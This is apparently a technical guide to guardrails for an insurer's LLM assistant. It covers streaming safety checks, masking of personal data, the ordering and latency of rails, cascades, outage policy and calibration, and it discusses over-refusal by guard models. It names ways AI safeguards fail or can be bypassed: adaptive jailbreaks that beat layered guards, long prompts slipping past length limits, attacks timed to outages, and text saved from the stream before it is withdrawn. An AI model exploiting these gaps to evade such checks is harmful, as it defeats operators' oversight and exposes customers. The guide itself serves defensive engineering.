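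Published accuracy figures for these checks should be read with caution. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors and found that they did far better on deliberately created errors than on errors that models had made naturally. All five also did worse on long sources, with F1 falling by 0.09 to 0.23 when the source exceeded 5,000 characters, or two to three pages. The insurer should therefore give the detector the relevant clauses, not the whole policy. It also needs to set the threshold using its own answers because, according to *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), a threshold of 0.5 might catch 90% of errors in one dataset and 60% in another.

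Even a fairly good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 80% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. At GPT-4's rate, 1,000 answers would include 93 unsupported ones. The detector would catch 74 of them and wrongly flag 91 supported answers, so fewer than half its alarms would be right. If a better model gave only 20 unsupported answers per 1,000, about 14% of the alarms would be right.

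Blocking every flagged answer would therefore annoy customers for little benefit. The assistant can instead drop the doubtful sentence and show the clause, so a false alarm does Whitfield little harm. It can also attach an exact quotation to each statement about cover, and code can confirm that the quotation appears in the policy. That doesn't prove that the quotation supports the statement, but Whitfield can compare the two. If the answer would decide whether she gets paid, a claims handler should check it first.

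## Checking a response while it is being streamed

Most chat applications stream their answers, so the user sees the words as the model produces them. Most rails, however, check finished text, so the user may have read the answer before the check finishes. According to *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), the application can either hold the answer back until the check finishes, which makes the user wait, or show the words first and risk exposing something harmful.

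### Four procedures on one answer

Suppose Whitfield asks how to dry out her kitchen. The model writes 300 tokens in 15 sentences of 20 tokens each, at 50 tokens a second, so the answer takes six seconds. The eighth sentence is "To speed this up, run a petrol generator in the kitchen with the windows shut to power heaters." The carbon monoxide in the exhaust could kill her, but the danger isn't clear until the sentence's twelfth token, "kitchen", which is token 152 of the answer.

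We assume that every detector recognises the danger once it has that word. A check on a sentence or a whole answer takes 36 ms, the time measured for the guard model in *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A check on a single token takes 2.33 ms, the figure from *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| Procedure | First words appear | Answer complete | Tokens shown from the bad sentence onwards |
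|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 6.04 s | 6.04 s | 0 |
| Release by sentence | 0.44 s | 6.04 s | 0 |
| Judge every token before release | 0.02 s | 6.70 s | 11 |
| Show first, check at the end, withdraw | 0.02 s | 6.00 s | 160 |

The 0.44 seconds is the time to write 20 tokens and check them. Checking after every token adds 300 × 2.33 ms, or 0.7 seconds, because the model waits for each check. Checking every token also lets through "To speed this up, run a petrol generator in the", since nothing in those 11 tokens is dangerous yet. That fragment is harmless, but showing a user half of another customer's address could do harm.

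Holding back text to check it delays every customer, though only a few would ever see a harmful answer. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, holding back whole answers to protect one reader makes customers wait nearly 17 extra hours in total for their first words. Releasing answers one sentence at a time gives the same protection with about 70 minutes of extra waiting.

Withdrawal protects innocent readers better than the 160-token exposure implies, because the application can remove text before they read it. At 240 words a minute, Whitfield would take about 26 seconds to reach the eighth sentence, which the application would remove after six seconds. Checking each finished sentence in the background, without delaying the stream, would cut the exposure to 21 tokens. But withdrawal does little against someone attempting a jailbreak, who can save the text as it arrives. It also can't undo a data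 leak, because the other customer's address has already reached Whitfield's browser.

Releasing the response one sentence at a time is the sensible default for the insurer. Few people will mind waiting 0.4 seconds for the first sentence, and later sentences arrive far faster than anyone can read them.

### Judging each token

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard adds two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 language model. One judges the user's prompt and the other judges the response after each new token, using the same severity levels and categories as the full-text version. Because the guard model keeps its earlier computation, it processes each token only once. A full-text guard that was sent the answer so far every 32 tokens would process 1,740 tokens to check a 300-token answer, unless the server stored the earlier computation.

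To train the response classifier, the team needed to know where each harmful answer turned harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic method:

1. Cut the answer off after a given token and have several language models continue it.
2. Have the full-text Qwen3Guard judge each completed answer, and continue only if at least 85% are unsafe or controversial.
3. Ask a large model whether the text up to the cut is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
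4. Take the first token that passes both tests as the start of the harm, and give that token and all later ones the answer's original label.

The third step matters because some models will continue almost any opening harmfully.

In use, Qwen3Guard flags an answer only after two consecutive alarms. If each harmless token has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one over 300 tokens is 26%. The chance of two in a row would be about 0.03% if the alarms were independent. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so the benefit is smaller. In Whitfield's case, the rule delays the flag until one token after "kitchen". The application should hold back the newest token until the next verdict, which takes about 20 ms.

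The Qwen Team puts the average loss from judging partial text at about two points. For the eight-billion-parameter model on English responses, F1 falls from 83.9% to 81.1% when the better-scoring mode is used for each benchmark. With strict mode throughout, Kavumba and colleagues list averages of 83.6% and 80.4% over six benchmarks, a loss of 3.2 points.

The team also had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. In almost 86% of them, the first alarm fell inside the marked sentence. The detector did worse when responses included the model's reasoning, which is less structured. It found the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about two-thirds of these cases.

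When the detector raises an alarm, the application can retry part of the answer instead of ending it. The Qwen Team connected the detector to CARE, a system that goes back to an earlier point in the answer and has the model try again. With a buffer of 40 tokens and up to five retries, the share of safe answers to a set of difficult prompts rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by another LLM. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at the speed in the example.

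### Forecasting where an answer is going

Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard estimates how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. During training, four language models each write four continuations of a partial answer, and a guard model scores the results from 0 to 1. The target for that point in the answer is the average:

target = (1/M) × Σ harm(prompt, text so far + continuation m)

M is the number of continuations, here 16. Suppose an answer begins "To make the break-in look convincing, start by". If 14 continuations score 1 and two score 0, the target is 0.875. Qwen3Guard's method would label the same text safe, because the opening gives no help yet. In live use, StreamGuard reads the text so far and returns one score, without writing continuations. The streaming guards the team timed took 2.4–9.5 ms per decision, less than an eight-billion-parameter Llama model needed to write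 its next token.

StreamGuard's average F1 on responses was 81.9%, against 80.4% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version at the same size and in strict mode. The team trained StreamGuard on material from the same collections as three of the six benchmarks, which may explain part of the lead. It did also win on two of the other three. On the 813 responses with marked sentences, the results were:

| First alarm | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard, streaming |
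|---|---|---|
| By the end of the marked sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Later | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never | 4.9% | 7.9% |

An alarm counts as on time even if it comes at the last word of the harmful sentence, so an application that displays each token immediately could still show users most of that sentence.

Forecasting also raises a policy question because it can stop an answer before the model has written anything wrong. The forecast depends on how other models tend to continue, but the insurer's own model might have been about to explain why staging a break-in is a crime. Using the highest of the 16 scores as the target, instead of the average, made this problem worse: false alarms on harmless text that looks harmful rose from 4.5% to 6.8%, though only 3.8% of harmful answers escaped.

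A second check can reduce such mistakes. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that stops at the word "overdose" in advice about preventing one. When its token-level guard raises an alarm, a second check predicts a summary of the rest of the answer, then reasons about whether the whole answer is safe. The system blocks the answer only if both checks find it unsafe. On four sets of sensitive but harmless prompts, its average over-refusal rate was 7.20%, compared with 28.37% for the small Qwen3Guard model it was built on.

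Much of that improvement was possible without a second check, because the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard refused only 11.41%. The second check can also generate up to 1,024 tokens while the main model keeps writing. Wang and colleagues report little extra delay, but the application still has to either withhold the new text until the verdict arrives or show it before then.

### Checking sentences while the model writes

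SentGuard reduces the delay of checking each sentence before release by running the guard model while the main model keeps writing. As the main model writes the second sentence into a hidden buffer, the guard model checks the first, and the application shows the first only if it passes. Like an exchange classifier, the guard model receives the question along with the answer so far.

Yu and colleagues calculated the delay by replaying responses with an average of 160 tokens in 16 chunks. Pausing the model for every check would add 16 × 36 ms, or 576 ms. With overlap, the response finishes only 36 ms late, because only the last check has nothing to run beside. This works as long as

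tokens per chunk ÷ tokens per second ≥ time per check

At 160 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 ms to write, which leaves plenty of time for the checks. At 320 tokens a second, it takes about 31 ms, so the checks fall behind and the total delay grows to 102.5 ms. These figures apply to the end of the answer and don't include the wait for the first sentence, which customers are most likely to notice.

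Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences. It also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point, ranging from about 4.5% to 15.2% across the benchmarks. Even the lowest of those rates would be too high for an insurer answering ordinary questions, though the benchmarks contain far more sensitive text than an insurer's customers write.

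Where a response is split into chunks may also affect accuracy. When Wei and colleagues ran a retrained SentGuard every ten tokens on one dataset, its F1 was 74.9%, compared with 85.5% on finished responses. The F1 of Qwen3Guard's streaming version fell less, from 84.6% to 80.8%. More frequent checks create more chances for a false alarm, but a model trained on complete sentences is probably also worse at judging fragments.

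### Using the main model's own states

Companies that run their own model can check a response without a separate guard model. ADTGuard, like the activation probes used against jailbreaks, reads the main model's internal activations. For each new token, it selects four layers, combines their activations with a running record of the answer, and produces a score before the application releases the token. It has about 16 million trainable parameters. On a 1,024-token answer, it increased the total time by 12.36%, from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds.

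*PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) describes a similar design that needs less computation because it can update its record at every token but calculate a score only at every tenth. In tests on three Qwen models, it reduced generation speed by less than 3%. In Whitfield's case, the dangerous word is token 152 and the next score comes at token 160, by which time the whole sentence is on her screen. Holding back each group of ten tokens until its score arrives would prevent this but delay the text by about 0.2 seconds.

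Of the unsafe responses PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length. This figure depends largely on where harm begins in the test data. No detector could sensibly flag the generator advice that early, since it starts almost halfway through the answer.

The false alarms are more of a concern. Depending on the version, PGuard wrongly stopped an average of 3.69–5.05% of harmless user messages and 2.32–2.80% of harmless responses. Each average combines two very different datasets. For responses, *PGuard* reports rates of 0.14–0.24% on Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, and 4.43–5.44% on WildChat, which contains real chatbot conversations. Qwen3Guard's streaming version stopped 1.03% of harmless responses on average, so reading the main model's states saves compute but doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms.

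### Why a label for the whole answer misleads

Streaming detectors face the same labelling problem as activation probes, because most safety datasets have only one label per response. Copying that label to every token of the answer to Whitfield would mark 140 tokens of good advice as harmful. Kavumba and colleagues point out that even opening words such as "I" and "The" would get the harmful label when they begin a harmful answer.

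Wei and colleagues measured the effect by training ADTGuard with copied labels and with refined ones.

| Training labels | F1 at the last token | F1 while streaming | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied to every token | 92.7% | 87.7% | 137 | 10 |
| Refined | 93.7% | 93.6% | 38 | 31 |

The false alarms and misses are from streaming. A developer who tested only finished answers would have seen a one-point difference but not the nearly 100 extra false alarms.

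The refined labels come from the detector itself. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful answer has a target of 1. After each round, the method records where the detector's score rose. If c is the share of the total rise that has happened by a given token, the next target is

target = β + (1 − β) × c

The weight β falls from 1 to 0 over the five rounds. Suppose β is 0.25, and 10% of the rise comes before the generator sentence and 90% by its end. The target is then 0.325 just before the sentence and 0.925 just after it. The method needs no extra labelling, but if the detector locates the harm too late, its next targets will contain the same error. That may be one reason misses rose from 10 to 31.

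A detector trained only on complete answers may have the opposite problem and react too slowly. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on full responses alone, it caught 61.3% of unsafe responses within two sentences on one benchmark. Adding partial responses to the training data, each labelled according to the text up to that point, raised this to 88.7%. Developers who adapt a guard model for streaming should therefore train and test it on answers cut off at many points.

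### Text that needs its own buffer

Providers send a streamed answer in chunks, and the text can be split at any point. If a tool returned an unmasked record and the model started to repeat a card number from it, a rail that checked each chunk separately would find only short groups of digits and let the whole number through.

Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, sets out a rule for blocking forbidden patterns in a stream. The rail adds each new chunk to what came before, checks the result, and withholds the chunk if it completes a pattern. That is enough to stop a forbidden phrase from appearing in full. It isn't enough for a card number, because most of the digits may already be on the screen when the last ones arrive. A masking rail has to hold text from the first character that could begin a match:

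| Chunk from the model | Shown to the customer | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| "We have card 5555 55" | "We have card" | "5555 55" |
| "55 5555 44" | Nothing | "5555 5555 5555 44" |
| "44 on file." | "[CARD_1] on file." | Nothing |

If the digits are a harmless quantity, the rail releases them as soon as the next character rules out a card number. The rail also needs that character to confirm a match, since 16 digits could be the start of a longer number. Similarly, in an example from Frost, a rule for the whole word "cat" matches the text so far, then stops matching when an "s" arrives. Frost's system blocks at the first match, which is reasonable for a forbidden phrase but could mask the wrong text.

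Rechecking only a fixed number of recent characters fails when a pattern has no maximum length, such as a rule that looks for "password" followed by a value anywhere later on the same line. Frost stores how much of each pattern has been matched so far. In 101,653 test cases with the text split in different places, this always gave the same decisions as rescanning everything. For 16,384 characters in chunks of 64, Frost took 30.2 ms and rescanning took 96.6 ms, but with chunks of 512, rescanning was faster. A 300-token answer has only about 1,200 characters, so the insurer can rescan it.

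A rail that masks names should wait for the end of the sentence, because name detectors rely on the surrounding words. Restoring placeholders also requires a buffer. If one chunk ends with "[PER" and the next begins with "SON_2]", searching each chunk separately misses the placeholder, and Whitfield sees it instead of her plumber's name.

JSON is riskier because an unfinished value can look complete. As the model writes a refund of 3500 pence, the amount reads first as 3, then 35, then 350, and a program that read the field too early could pay 35p. Nobody is waiting to read a tool call, so the application should collect the whole object and run every check on it before acting. If a web page fills in a form as the model writes, it can display each field once the following comma or brace shows that the value is complete. It should treat the form as a draft until the whole object passes every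 check, because a later field may contradict an earlier one.

The insurer could use these rules:

| Text | Hold it until |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prose, including names | The sentence ends and passes its checks |
| Digits that could be a card number | The next character confirms or rules out a match |
| A placeholder | The closing bracket arrives and code restores the value |
| A link or image | The address is complete and on the approved list |
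| A tool call | The whole object has passed every check |

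## Combining the rails within a latency and cost budget

The insurer now has about ten checks to fit around each model call. Some protect data or money only if they finish before a particular step, and every check the customer waits for makes the assistant slower.

### The order of checks for one request

Suppose Whitfield uploads Tomasz Reid's invoice again and asks the insurer to pay it.

| Moment | Check | What must wait for it |
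|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | Mask personal data and look for hidden instructions | Adding the invoice to the prompt |
| The message arrives | Mask personal data | Any call to an outside service |
| The model call starts | Check the message for harm and jailbreaks | Showing an answer or running a tool |
| The model writes a tool call | Parse it, apply the schema, restore the real values and compare them with the records | The payment |
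| The tool returns a result | Mask it and look for hidden instructions | The next model call |
| The model writes a sentence | Check it for harm, unsupported claims and new personal data | Showing the sentence |
| The sentence passes | Restore the placeholders and escape the text | Display |

The insurer masks the message before sending it to the provider because it can't take the text back afterwards. A guard model hosted by another company should also receive only the masked message. A guard on the insurer's own servers can read the original, so it can start without waiting for masking. The insurer restores the masked details last, once the answer has passed its personal-data check.

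The insurer can check the invoice as soon as she uploads it, while she is still typing and nobody is waiting for an answer.

### Running a check beside the model call

Suppose masking takes 13 ms, about what the fastest name-detecting design needed for a short résumé. The guard model takes 100 ms, and the main model takes 400 ms to produce its first token. If each step waits for the one before, the first token arrives after

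13 + 100 + 400 = 513 ms

The guard and the main model both need only the masked message, so they can start together. The application holds the answer until the guard's verdict arrives:

13 + max(100, 400) = 413 ms

The guard now adds nothing to the wait and could take four times as long without delaying anyone. If the insurer releases the answer sentence by sentence, at the speeds used for streaming, Whitfield sees her first sentence after about 0.83 seconds instead of 0.93.

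When the guard and the main model run at the same time, the insurer pays for some answers that nobody will read. But if the guard blocks 0.5% of messages, running it first would save at most 0.5% of the spending on the main model, and every customer would wait another 100 ms. Running them together is therefore better for the insurer, though running the guard first might be better for a public chatbot that blocks a fifth of its traffic.

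*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model at Uber that must approve each request before the agent starts and each response before the user gets it. This is the simplest safe design for software that can act. The insurer can check the request while the agent runs, as long as its code executes no tool call before the guard model approves the request, since a tool call has no effect until it is executed.

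When several checks run in parallel, the customer waits for the slowest one. If three checks each finish within 100 ms in 90% of requests, and their delays are independent, all three finish within 100 ms in only 73% of requests (0.9³). The insurer should therefore measure the delay of the whole group.

A request with several steps can also trigger the same check more than once. Whitfield's payment takes three model calls: one to look up the policy, one to request the payment and one to write the answer. A rail attached to every call would check her message three times. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes an input judge that avoids this by running once for each unique message. Tool results are new text, so each still needs its own check.

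### Rails in the application, a gateway or the provider's service

A gateway is a server through which a company's applications send their model calls. The insurer can run rails there, as well as in its own application and in the model provider's service.

| | Application | Shared gateway | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Any rule, different for each product | Central rules with settings for each application | The categories and settings on offer |
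| Context available | The logged-in customer, the records and the source of each document | Prompts and answers, plus whatever the application adds | The prompt and answer, and the model's activations |
| Exposure of personal data | Stays inside the application | Reaches the gateway and perhaps its logs | Has already left the company |
| Upkeep | Every team maintains its own rails | One team maintains them for everybody | The provider does most of it, and can change it |

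The refund rule belongs in the application because only the application has the data on who has logged in and what they paid. Masking belongs there too, unless the company is willing to let the gateway handle unmasked messages.

A jailbreak guard suits a gateway better, since every product needs much the same one. LiteLLM's *LLM as a Judge* describes gateway software in which an administrator sets the judge's criteria, its threshold and what happens after a failed check. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* reports that Singapore runs a central service of this kind for its public-service chatbots, with a small general-purpose LLM as the judge. Uber's agents also share one guard model and one list of known attacks, but each has its own list of permitted requests. When staff add an attack to the shared list, every agent gets the protection.

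A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it. The insurer should keep the provider's API key in the gateway, so that no team can call the model directly by mistake.

Running a check inside the application can also save time. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (Broyde and Joshi, 2026) measured 39 ms for a classifier on the same machine as the application and 569 ms for an LLM judge in the cloud. Distance accounts for only part of that gap, because a hosted model that returned numbers instead of text took 122 ms.

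NeMo Guardrails can run inside an application or as a shared service. The developer lists the checks for each position on the request path in a configuration file, and the software runs them around the model call. Checks at the same position normally run in the order listed, but a setting lets them run in parallel. Masking should not run in parallel with other checks, because they would receive the unmasked text.

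*Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (Geada, 2026), published on Red Hat's developer site in September, covers developing and testing prompt-injection rails on a local machine. NVIDIA supplies an evaluation tool that shows policy compliance, delay, and the number of tokens and model calls for each configuration, so a team can measure the effect of each additional rail before customers notice it.

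### Choosing a guard model under a 100 ms limit

Uber required nine out of ten guard checks to finish within 100 ms. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't meet this limit consistently because of network and serving delays, so Pal and colleagues compared models that Uber could run itself.

| Model | Median time | Harmless requests approved | Attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
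| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |

The fastest model would have turned away at least a third of honest customers. The chosen one has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which makes it quick for its size. It also approved twice as many attacks as the 150 ms model, so the time limit made the system less secure. An insurer that runs its guard in parallel with a 400 ms wait has time for either model. It can choose between them on their mistakes alone, weighing the extra attacks the 150 ms model catches against the few more harmless requests it blocks.

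Uber then made the chosen model much faster. The guard outputs a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of its input is policy text that never changes, so the server stores the result of processing that part and processes only the new message. In load tests on one accelerator, the median check took 19–25 ms and 90% of checks finished within about 61 ms. The slowest 1% took more than 100 ms once the load reached 30 requests a second. These times exclude network latency.

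The written policy also affected accuracy. With only a general description of each agent, the guard caught 57.3% of requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking assistant to book a flight. A refined list of permitted requests raised this to 93.5%. Adding a list of forbidden requests increased the share of attacks caught from 97.0% to 99.2%, but it also increased false blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%. The test messages came mostly from templates and an LLM. Uber reports false blocks below 1% in production.

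### Cascades with one threshold and with two

The jailbreak cascades described earlier escalate whatever looks suspicious. *COGNIT-Guard*, by contrast, escalates whatever its first classifier is unsure about. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, built it for Chinese questions about law and compliance, where honest people often mention crimes. The first classifier runs on an ordinary processor and gives a probability that the message is harmful. Its confidence is the larger of two numbers:

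confidence = max(P(harmful), P(harmless))

At 0.70 or above, the first verdict stands. Below that, a 322-million-parameter model running on a specialised chip makes the decision. Chen's method chooses the threshold that minimises the error rate plus an extra penalty for false alarms, while keeping the average delay within a set limit.

In a live test on 130 questions, the first classifier settled 123 in an average of 38.91 ms each. The other seven took 89.48 ms:

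(123 × 38.91 + 7 × 89.48) ÷ 130 = 41.63 ms

The cascade was right on 129 of the 130 and raised no false alarms on the 48 harmless questions. These results probably overstate its performance, since the same threshold gave an accuracy of 97.3% and a false-positive rate of 2.5% in an offline test on 635 questions.

The cascade also saves little time. The larger model reaches a verdict in 21.77 ms, faster than the first-stage classifier, but sending it the text takes another 28.80 ms. Using it for everything would therefore take about 51 ms, 9 ms more than the cascade. If engineers cut the sending time below about 19 ms, the cascade would be slower than the larger model alone. Teams can compare these times before building two stages to check whether a cascade would be faster.

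Routing by confidence also depends on calibrated scores. For example, about 80% of the messages that score 0.8 should be harmful. The first classifier's scores determine which messages are escalated, but they were off by 13.1 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 for the larger model. Choosing the threshold on separate data helps only while the traffic stays similar to that data. On general safety questions, even the best version of the larger model was right only 65% of the time.

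Broyde and Joshi found that a cascade can miss more violations than either of its checks alone. They tested their local classifier and cloud judge on 1,000 texts for a clinic's assistant, half of which broke its policy. The classifier missed nine violations and the judge missed seven others. A simple cascade, which passes every text the classifier scores below 0.5 and sends the rest to the judge, missed all 16. The classifier's nine misses never reached the judge, and the judge passed seven violations that the classifier had flagged.

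Two thresholds worked much better. The application passed texts scoring below 0.20, blocked those at 0.80 or above and sent only those in between to the judge. It then missed three violations, raised no false alarms and escalated 1.9% of the texts. At that rate, the average check would take about 50 ms (39 + 0.019 × 569). Broyde and Joshi calculated these results from stored verdicts on largely synthetic texts, so the insurer will get different numbers. The improvement should still carry over, because the first check can now block a high-scoring text without confirmation from the second.

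The larger model in *COGNIT-Guard* is a decision model, a recent type that returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing text. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists several others, including Jev from TypeSafe and a service from OpenAI. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety, cost and latency.

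Such a model may need training before it can serve as a rail. Chen's model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless legal questions before fine-tuning and only one after. Saha warns that people often use the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. Published comparisons can narrow the choice, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that guard models have no common evaluation standard.

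### When a rail doesn't answer in time

Any rail that depends on a server will sometimes time out. The application can then fail open (pass the text unchecked), fail closed (block the text), or degrade to a more limited service that doesn't need the check.

Failing closed everywhere is the cautious choice, but an outage in any rail then blocks requests. If three rails are each available 99.9% of the time and their outages don't coincide, at least one is down for about two hours a month. With failing open, if a guard is down 0.1% of the time and one message in 1,000 is harmful, only one in a million is both harmful and unchecked. That estimate assumes harmful messages arrive independently of outages, but an attacker can wait for an outage, or cause a timeout if long messages slow the guard down.

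The insurer should choose by the harm that an unchecked text could do and whether anybody could undo it:

| Missing check | What the application does |
|---|---|
| Masking | Fails closed: sends nothing to the provider and offers a form or a phone number |
| Hidden instructions in the invoice | Degrades: answers without the invoice and says so |
| Harm or jailbreak in the message | Degrades: answers with all tools switched off and the output rails on |
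| Payment against the records | Fails closed: puts the payment in a queue for staff |
| Harm in the answer | Degrades: shows the relevant policy clause |
| Whether the question is about insurance | Fails open and logs the gap |

If the message check and the answer check run on the same server, they will probably fail together. When they do, the application should show a fixed message, because it has no working check for harmful text.

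With a time limit of 100 ms, Uber's guard would time out on slightly more than 1% of checks at 50 requests a second. The insurer's guard runs in parallel with the model call, so a limit of 400 ms would avoid most of those timeouts without making anyone wait longer.

Length limits need the same decision. Uber's guard accepts up to 4,096 tokens and rejects the 2.1% of prompts that are longer. If an application let those prompts through unchecked, anyone could bypass the guard by adding text. The insurer could split long messages into overlapping parts and check each one, or send them to a slower model that can read them whole.

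### Rails that miss the same attacks

Teams often justify several rails with simple multiplication. If two rails each miss 10% of attacks, both should miss only 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. That holds only if their errors are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for miss rates p₁ and p₂:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ is 0 for independent errors and 1 if two equally good rails miss exactly the same attacks. For two rails that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, which gives:

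| Correlation | Attacks that both rails miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a moderate correlation removes much of the expected benefit. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure this correlation for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The safeguards included a guard model, two activation probes and a filter for unlikely text. They used an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard in turn to seek answers to 100 harmful requests.

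They first compared which requests got past each safeguard. Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When they attacked the unprotected model twice, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests were easier to get answered than others. The test therefore couldn't show that any two safeguards shared a blind spot.

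A second test sent the same 800 attack prompts through every safeguard, which is the situation the formula describes. Two safeguards were perfectly correlated because neither blocked any prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. A correlation is therefore of little use until the team knows that each rail blocks some attacks.

The third test attacked the assembled system. None of the four pairs tested let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. Larger combinations also did worse than the separate measurements predicted:

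| | Predicted from separate tests | Measured together |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded against six layers, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Harmless requests refused with all seven layers | 60% | 83% |

The six layers together still beat the best single layer, which let through 64.7%. Adding the guard model helped far more than adding weak layers. By itself, it cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. With all seven layers the rate was 2.3%, too close to 3% to show any benefit from the other six.

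The refusals are the stronger argument against combining many rails. Vicuna alone refused 8% of the harmless requests. All seven layers together refused 83%, including 23 of the 100 requests that no single layer had refused. Two of the layers change the prompt or the way the model answers, which altered what the other layers had to judge. The requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so an insurer's customers would be refused less often. But the team had set the adjustable thresholds to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, so a low false-positive rate in separate tests didn't prevent the high refusal rate.

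The guard model's miss rate rose from 3% to 19% against a different automated attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts. An insurer relying on that guard model alone would have been poorly protected, which is a good reason to add a second rail. But the second rail has to catch what the first one misses, and six of these seven caught very little.

Other results are more encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues found that an activation probe and a text classifier made fairly different mistakes. In Broyde and Joshi's test on 1,000 texts, the classifier made 11 errors and the judge made eight, with none in common. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because independent checks would share only about 0.09 errors on average. Checks with a correlation of 0.5 would share nearly five, so the result argues against a strong correlation on texts that nobody had adapted to beat the checks.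 Combining several LLM judges, which are more alike, brought only modest gains in the work on Singapore's service.

All of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests used single messages and two older seven-billion-parameter models, so their percentages won't transfer to a current system. The insurer can still use their method. Before adding a rail, it can run the rail on the attacks that its present rails missed and on a few thousand harmless messages. If the new rail catches few of those attacks, it will mostly add delay and false alarms. If it catches many, the insurer should turn it on in a test copy of the whole application and have people both attack the copy and ask it ordinary questions about burst pipes.

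## Setting thresholds and measuring what the rails do

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so most of a rail's alarms can be false even if the rail is accurate. Suppose one request in 1,000 to the insurer's assistant is an attack, and a rail has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 requests, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. The share of its alarms that are right is

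95 ÷ (95 + 999) = 8.7%

If π is the share of requests that are attacks, the general formula is

precision = π × recall ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05%, which Anthropic reached on real traffic, would leave about 50 false alarms and raise precision to 66%. Perfect recall at the original 1% false-positive rate would raise precision only to 9.1%.

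| Attacks | Alarms that are right, 1% false-positive rate | Alarms that are right, 0.05% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 16% |

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits this result to Axelsson's work on detecting intruders in computer networks. It also cites a count from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or between two and 13 a day, were true attacks. Almost half of the alerts had correctly matched a rule, but the activity had a business reason.

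### False alarms from several rails

Each rail adds its own false alarms. If five rails each wrongly stop 1% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they stop

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

If five rails each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, the combined rate is 1% if they all flag the same messages, and it can't exceed 5% unless the rails affect one another. If mistakes were independent across rails and messages, the rails would interrupt about 40% of harmless customers over a conversation of ten messages. In practice, a customer whose way of writing sets off a rail once will probably set it off again, so fewer customers are affected, but some of them can hardly use the assistant.

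The insurer should therefore limit the share of harmless messages and responses that all its rails together wrongly stop, and divide that limit among them. A limit of 0.5% allows five rails about 0.1% each. PGuard wrongly stopped roughly 2–5% in tests, so it would exceed the total limit by itself.

### Calibration

A threshold is easier to choose if the scores are calibrated. The usual measure of how far they are off is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bands more weight. If a guard is 95% confident in 600 verdicts but right on 80% of them, and 60% confident in 400 verdicts and right on 55%, its ECE is

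0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose LLMs as moderators and found all of them overconfident. A correction called temperature scaling divides each logit by a constant T before turning it into a probability. With T = 4, a logit of 4 becomes 1, and the score falls from 0.98 to 0.73. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8–6.0. Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of messages, so it can't make a weak detector better at separating attacks from harmless messages.

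Temperature scaling also can't correct for how rare attacks are. Half of Hu's test items were harmful. A calibrated score of 0.9 on that set means odds of nine to one that the item is harmful. If the insurer's attacks look like the test set's but make up only one message in 1,000, the odds fall to 9 × 1/999, a probability of 0.9%. Platt scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes alongside temperature scaling, can make this correction because it also adds a constant to the logit. The insurer should fit that constant on a sample of its own traffic.

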